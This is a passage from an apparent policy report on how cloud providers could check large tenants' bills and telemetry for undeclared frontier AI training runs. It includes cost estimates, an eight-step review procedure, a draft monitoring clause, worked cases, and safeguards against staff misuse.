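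The result depends mainly on how many customers leave. Doubling the running cost of content inspection would raise its total cost by only 10%. If the loss of revenue were 0.1% instead of 2%, the total would fall to $145 million, and at 10% it would be $4.6 billion. Changing the profit margin by the same proportion would have the same effect, but a provider knows its margin and can only guess how many customers would leave. The evidence from 2013 does not narrow that guess much.

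A law covering every domestic provider would reduce the loss. If only foreign customers could avoid inspection by leaving, and they supplied a third of revenue, losing 2% of their business would put the cost of content inspection at $400 million, still twice the assumed benefit.

The average also doesn't show how much the largest tenants matter. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth $15 billion a year at the full rate. On these assumptions, losing one tenant of that size would cost $4.5 billion in profit, more than even usage checks would be worth. Since monitoring is aimed at frontier developers, a provider should find out what they would accept before choosing a design.

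If the provider rented out an average tenant's chips again after a month, it would lose about $5.6 million in profit instead of $67.5 million. Finding a new tenant that quickly is plausible while worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure is growing by 55% a year, as it was in the third quarter of 2026, but much less plausible in a slump.

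## Putting the steps together: a worked case

A provider can keep its costs low by checking only its largest tenants' records, but it still needs a procedure for reaching a decision from a tenant's bill. The procedure below builds on the proposal by Heim and colleagues and applies it to the hypothetical tenant, which orders 40,000 H100 chips for 90 days of "scientific simulation". In this example, the tenant and the machines are in the United States, no law requires the provider to report large tenants, and the tenant has signed a monitoring clause like the one drafted later in this section.

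| Step | Data used | Permission | Who decides | Record kept | In use today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the customer | Company documents, owners, source of payment | Account terms | Compliance officer | Documents and result | Yes, in varying depth |
| 2. Take a declaration | Purpose, owner, largest planned training run | Monitoring clause | Compliance officer | Signed, dated statement | For export controls, but not for training size |
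| 3. Calculate possible operations | Chip count and hours | Provider's use of its own bills | Analyst | Range and assumptions | The data exist; the check is a proposal |
| 4. Compare with telemetry | Cluster power; volume and timing of traffic | Monitoring clause | Nobody; software only raises an alert | Score, readings, software version | Proposal |
| 5. Review the mismatch | Records from steps 1 to 4 | Monitoring clause | Two reviewers | Written reasons | Proposal |
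| 6. Question the tenant | The tenant's answers | Monitoring clause | The same reviewers | Letters and replies | For some managed AI services |
| 7. Offer proof | Attestation reports or an auditor's finding | Tenant's consent | Tenant and provider agree the method | The finding, without the tenant's files | Proposal, though parts exist |
| 8. Close, suspend or report | The case file | Monitoring clause, including consent to a report | Senior lawyer outside the review team | Decision, reasons, any appeal | Suspension only |

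At every step, staff may open the tenant's code, data or model weights only if the tenant consents in writing or a binding order requires it, so an alert alone does not permit them to.

### From the order to the alert

The compliance officer first establishes who owns the tenant and where its $432 million comes from. Some chip buyers already have to make similar checks. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), certain advanced chips may go to China only if the recipient screens out unauthorised remote users. If the recipient will rent the chips out, the exporter must also identify intended remote users in certain countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

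The provider asks for a declaration from anyone renting 2,500 or more H100s. At 50% utilisation, 2,500 H100s could perform about 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The provider's sales staff would be negotiating with customers of that size anyway. The questions have to be precise, because an answer such as "scientific simulation" is too vague to be clearly false. The provider therefore asks whether any job will train an AI model and how many operations the largest job will use. The tenant answers that it will not train any AI models.

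Heim and colleagues suggest that where a law requires developers to notify the government of large training runs, the provider could ask for proof of notification before giving them access to the chips.

An analyst calculates from the bill that the tenant could perform between 6 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations, depending on utilisation and numerical precision. A frontier run is therefore possible. Two weeks after the work starts, the classifier puts the probability of training at 93%.

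The provider has to choose in advance what probability triggers an alert. Rahman and Tajdari designed their classifier so that users can adjust this threshold without retraining the model. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms, and a cloud company to set the threshold higher to avoid flagging legitimate customers. This provider chose 90%, sustained for a full day. The workload meets that threshold, so the software raises an alert.

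### From the alert to the outcome

The two reviewers, a network engineer and a compliance specialist, look for ordinary explanations first. The meter might belong to another customer's machines, or the tenant might have updated its declaration. Neither is true here, so they write to the tenant, describe the mismatch and ask for an answer within five working days.

They need to write quickly because the cluster can perform almost enough operations in a week to reach the EU's threshold for a whole model. But they should be slow to suspend service, because each day of wrongful suspension would waste $4.8 million of computing.

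The tenant replies that its purchasing department filled in the form incorrectly. It says about 30% of the chip-hours go to training 12 neural networks that imitate the slowest parts of the simulation, and none will take more than 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Heim and colleagues anticipated that a customer might respond by showing that it trained several small models instead of one large one.

The tenant and the provider agree on an independent auditor, who signs a confidentiality agreement and examines the code and job logs at the tenant's office. The auditor checks that the logs account for all the chip-hours on the provider's bill, then sends the provider a one-page finding that supports the tenant's answer. The tenant corrects its declaration, and the senior lawyer closes the case without anyone at the provider having opened the tenant's files.

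Suitable auditors may become easier to find. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. However, a safety auditor may have little experience matching job logs to cloud bills, and has a reason to be lenient if the tenant alone chooses and pays them.

### A monitoring clause in plain words

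The numbers in this draft are illustrative.

> 1. This clause applies if you rent 2,500 or more H100 chips, or their equivalent. You will tell us who owns you, what you will run and how large your largest AI training run will be, and you will tell us if any of this changes.
> 2. To check your statement, we will use your bill, your cluster's power consumption, and the volume and timing of traffic between your machines. We will not use the results for sales, pricing or our own AI development.
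> 3. Only our review team, the lawyer who decides your case, our internal auditors and anyone hearing your appeal may see the results. We will delete detailed readings after 30 days and case files after two years, unless a case is open or the law requires us to keep them.
> 4. If two reviewers find a mismatch, we will explain it to you and give you five working days to answer. You may offer attestation or an independent auditor whom we both accept.
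> 5. This clause gives us no right to open your code, data or model weights. To check your statement, we will open them only with your separate written consent or under a binding order.
> 6. If you do not answer, or your statement was seriously false, we may suspend your service after 48 hours' notice. We may also report your identity, your chip-hours and our conclusion to the US Commerce Department. You consent to that report, and we will send you a copy unless the law forbids it.
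> 7. You may appeal to a senior officer who has not worked on your case and who will decide within three working days. Except in an emergency, we will not suspend or report you before that decision.
> 8. We will not change this clause during your rental unless you agree.

Paragraph 5 keeps the provider's inspection rights narrow, so the tenant's files are less likely to lose their protection under US communications law. Paragraph 6 supplies the consent a provider needs before it can voluntarily disclose a customer's records to a US agency.

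The closest real equivalent to the declaration is the *End User Certificate GPU* (2025), which Exoscale, a European cloud company, requires for some advanced Nvidia chips. Customers certify that they will not use the chips for prohibited military or weapons purposes, and that neither their headquarters nor their majority owners are in listed countries. They must report changes of headquarters or parent company. Exoscale records who accepted the certificate, when, and which version. It may audit customers' compliance evidence and suspend service if it believes in good faith that there is a heightened export risk.

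The certificate is a good model for paragraph 1, but it has no question about the size of training runs, no list of the signals that Exoscale will check and no appeal process. It also states that remote access to the chips is an export under US law, which goes further than the Commerce Department's long-standing position.

Nvidia's terms for its Cloud Functions service are closer to paragraph 2, because they match each kind of data to a purpose. Nvidia collects configuration data to set up systems, workload metrics (such as chip running time) to run the service and bill for it, and logs to trace faults. But it may also use the metrics to improve "related products and services", which is too broad for a tenant that competes with Nvidia.

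CoreWeave's public terms, last modified in June 2022, give it a much broader right than the draft allows. It may "access, read, preserve, and disclose any information" that it reasonably believes necessary to investigate a possible breach. It may also suspend reserved machines as soon as it discovers a material violation. Under its *Custom Instance Agreement*, GPUhub monitors for illegal content on services that customers expose to others, suspends the account immediately if it finds a violation, and may report suspected crimes to the police. Immediate suspension makes more sense for illegal content that staff can see than for a classifier's guess about a lawful activity.

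A frontier developer might refuse the draft clause altogether. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI restricts usage statistics and also bars CoreWeave from trying to derive the "underlying algorithms" of anything in OpenAI's environment. A classifier that identified a model's design from telemetry could breach that term, so the parties would have to amend it before step 4.

### Variant one: a climate-modelling group

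Suppose the tenant is a climate-modelling group that does no AI training, but the classifier mistakes the regular rhythm of its simulation for training. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen, because their scientific tests were small. The tests included fast Fourier transforms, a standard mathematical operation, and simulations of interacting particles.

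The most likely mistake is reporting the group on an unreviewed alert. An engineer on the night shift sees "training detected" and forwards it to the Commerce Department. The group finds out when an official calls. If no official calls, the provider should find the mistake in a weekly check that matches every outgoing report to a signed decision, because this report won't have one.

The provider then withdraws the report in writing and tells both the group and the department what went wrong. It should also change the words on the screen to "differs from declaration", because that is all the software has established. Finally, it should stop the review system from sending anything outside the company without the lawyer's approval.

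The group can clear itself by sharing readings of numerical precision or by showing an auditor its code, which many climate modellers publish anyway. Its storage bill may also help, since climate simulations often write very large amounts of output.

### Variant two: a lab that misdescribed its run

Now suppose the tenant is an AI lab training a language model on all 40,000 chips. When the reviewers write to the lab, it answers only that its work is confidential.

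A reviewer who is sure the lab is lying may look for proof in records collected for another purpose. The security team keeps a log of the internet addresses that each cluster contacts, to detect intruders. The reviewer asks a colleague for the log and finds the address of a company that sells text for training language models. The lab agreed to security monitoring, but not to this use of the log.

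The reviewer's next letter exposes the mistake by mentioning the text supplier. The lab's lawyer asks how the provider knew, since neither a bill nor a power reading could have shown it. The security team's access records would also show a search that wasn't linked to any security incident.

The provider should tell the lab, remove the log from the case file and assign two new reviewers, who can still find a mismatch using the permitted records. If the lab again refuses to explain, the provider can suspend it for not answering, which is much easier to prove than a false declaration. Heim and colleagues suggest a less drastic option, which is to reduce the customer's computing power while the investigation continues. With 10,000 chips instead of 40,000, the run would proceed at roughly a quarter of its speed.

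If the provider reports the lab, it should name the lab, give its chip-hours, and say that the telemetry resembled training and that the lab declined to explain. The provider has no evidence that the model is dangerous and should not imply that it does.

### Variant three: a tenant using confidential computing

In this variant the tenant runs its work on 5,000 confidential servers. The reviewers can still follow steps 1 to 6 and should not treat the encryption itself as a mismatch.

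The tenant has carelessly saved some unencrypted checkpoints to ordinary storage. An engineer repairing a storage fault notices them and opens one out of curiosity about what the customer is building. The repair did not require opening the file, and the company had not authorised it, so the engineer may have committed a crime.

The storage log shows who opened the file and when, and an auditor comparing it with the repair ticket would see that the engineer had no reason to open it. A decoy file that no genuine job uses could raise an alarm sooner. The provider must tell the tenant and keep what the engineer saw out of the case. The exception for evidence of crime found by accident would not apply, because the engineer opened the file deliberately.

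The tenant could then offer attestation. Suppose 4,960 of the 5,000 servers return reports matching a program that an independent auditor has approved, and the tenant says the other 40 are spares. Even if those 40 ran for the full 90 days, their 320 chips could perform only about 8 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of 10²⁵, so the lawyer can close the case. Until someone demonstrates such a check on a cluster this large, a visit from the auditor is more realistic.

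### Safeguards against misuse by the provider's staff

People might misuse an alert for commercial gain as well as out of curiosity. A provider that develops its own models could learn when a rival has started a large run, and an employee could trade shares on the same information. Sales staff might use the alert to sell the tenant more chips.

According to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies typically audit employees' access to customer data, including who opened it, when, and whether they had permission. The same controls need to cover bills and telemetry once the provider uses them to judge customers. Every search should require a case number, and the system should record the search in a log that reviewers cannot edit. Until an alert needs review, analysts can work with a code instead of the tenant's name, although the largest tenants will be easy to guess.

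The reviewers should not report to the sales department or to anyone who develops AI models. They should also sign confidentiality undertakings. CoreWeave already has to ensure that everyone authorised to access Meta's data does so. Internal auditors can read every case file rather than a sample, because a provider with 40 tenants above the size threshold might get only about 11 alerts.

Managers can misuse the system too, for example by pressing reviewers to drop a case against a valuable customer or to open one against a rival. Reviewers therefore need a way to complain to the company's board, and the provider should publish yearly counts of alerts, suspensions, reports and staff breaches.
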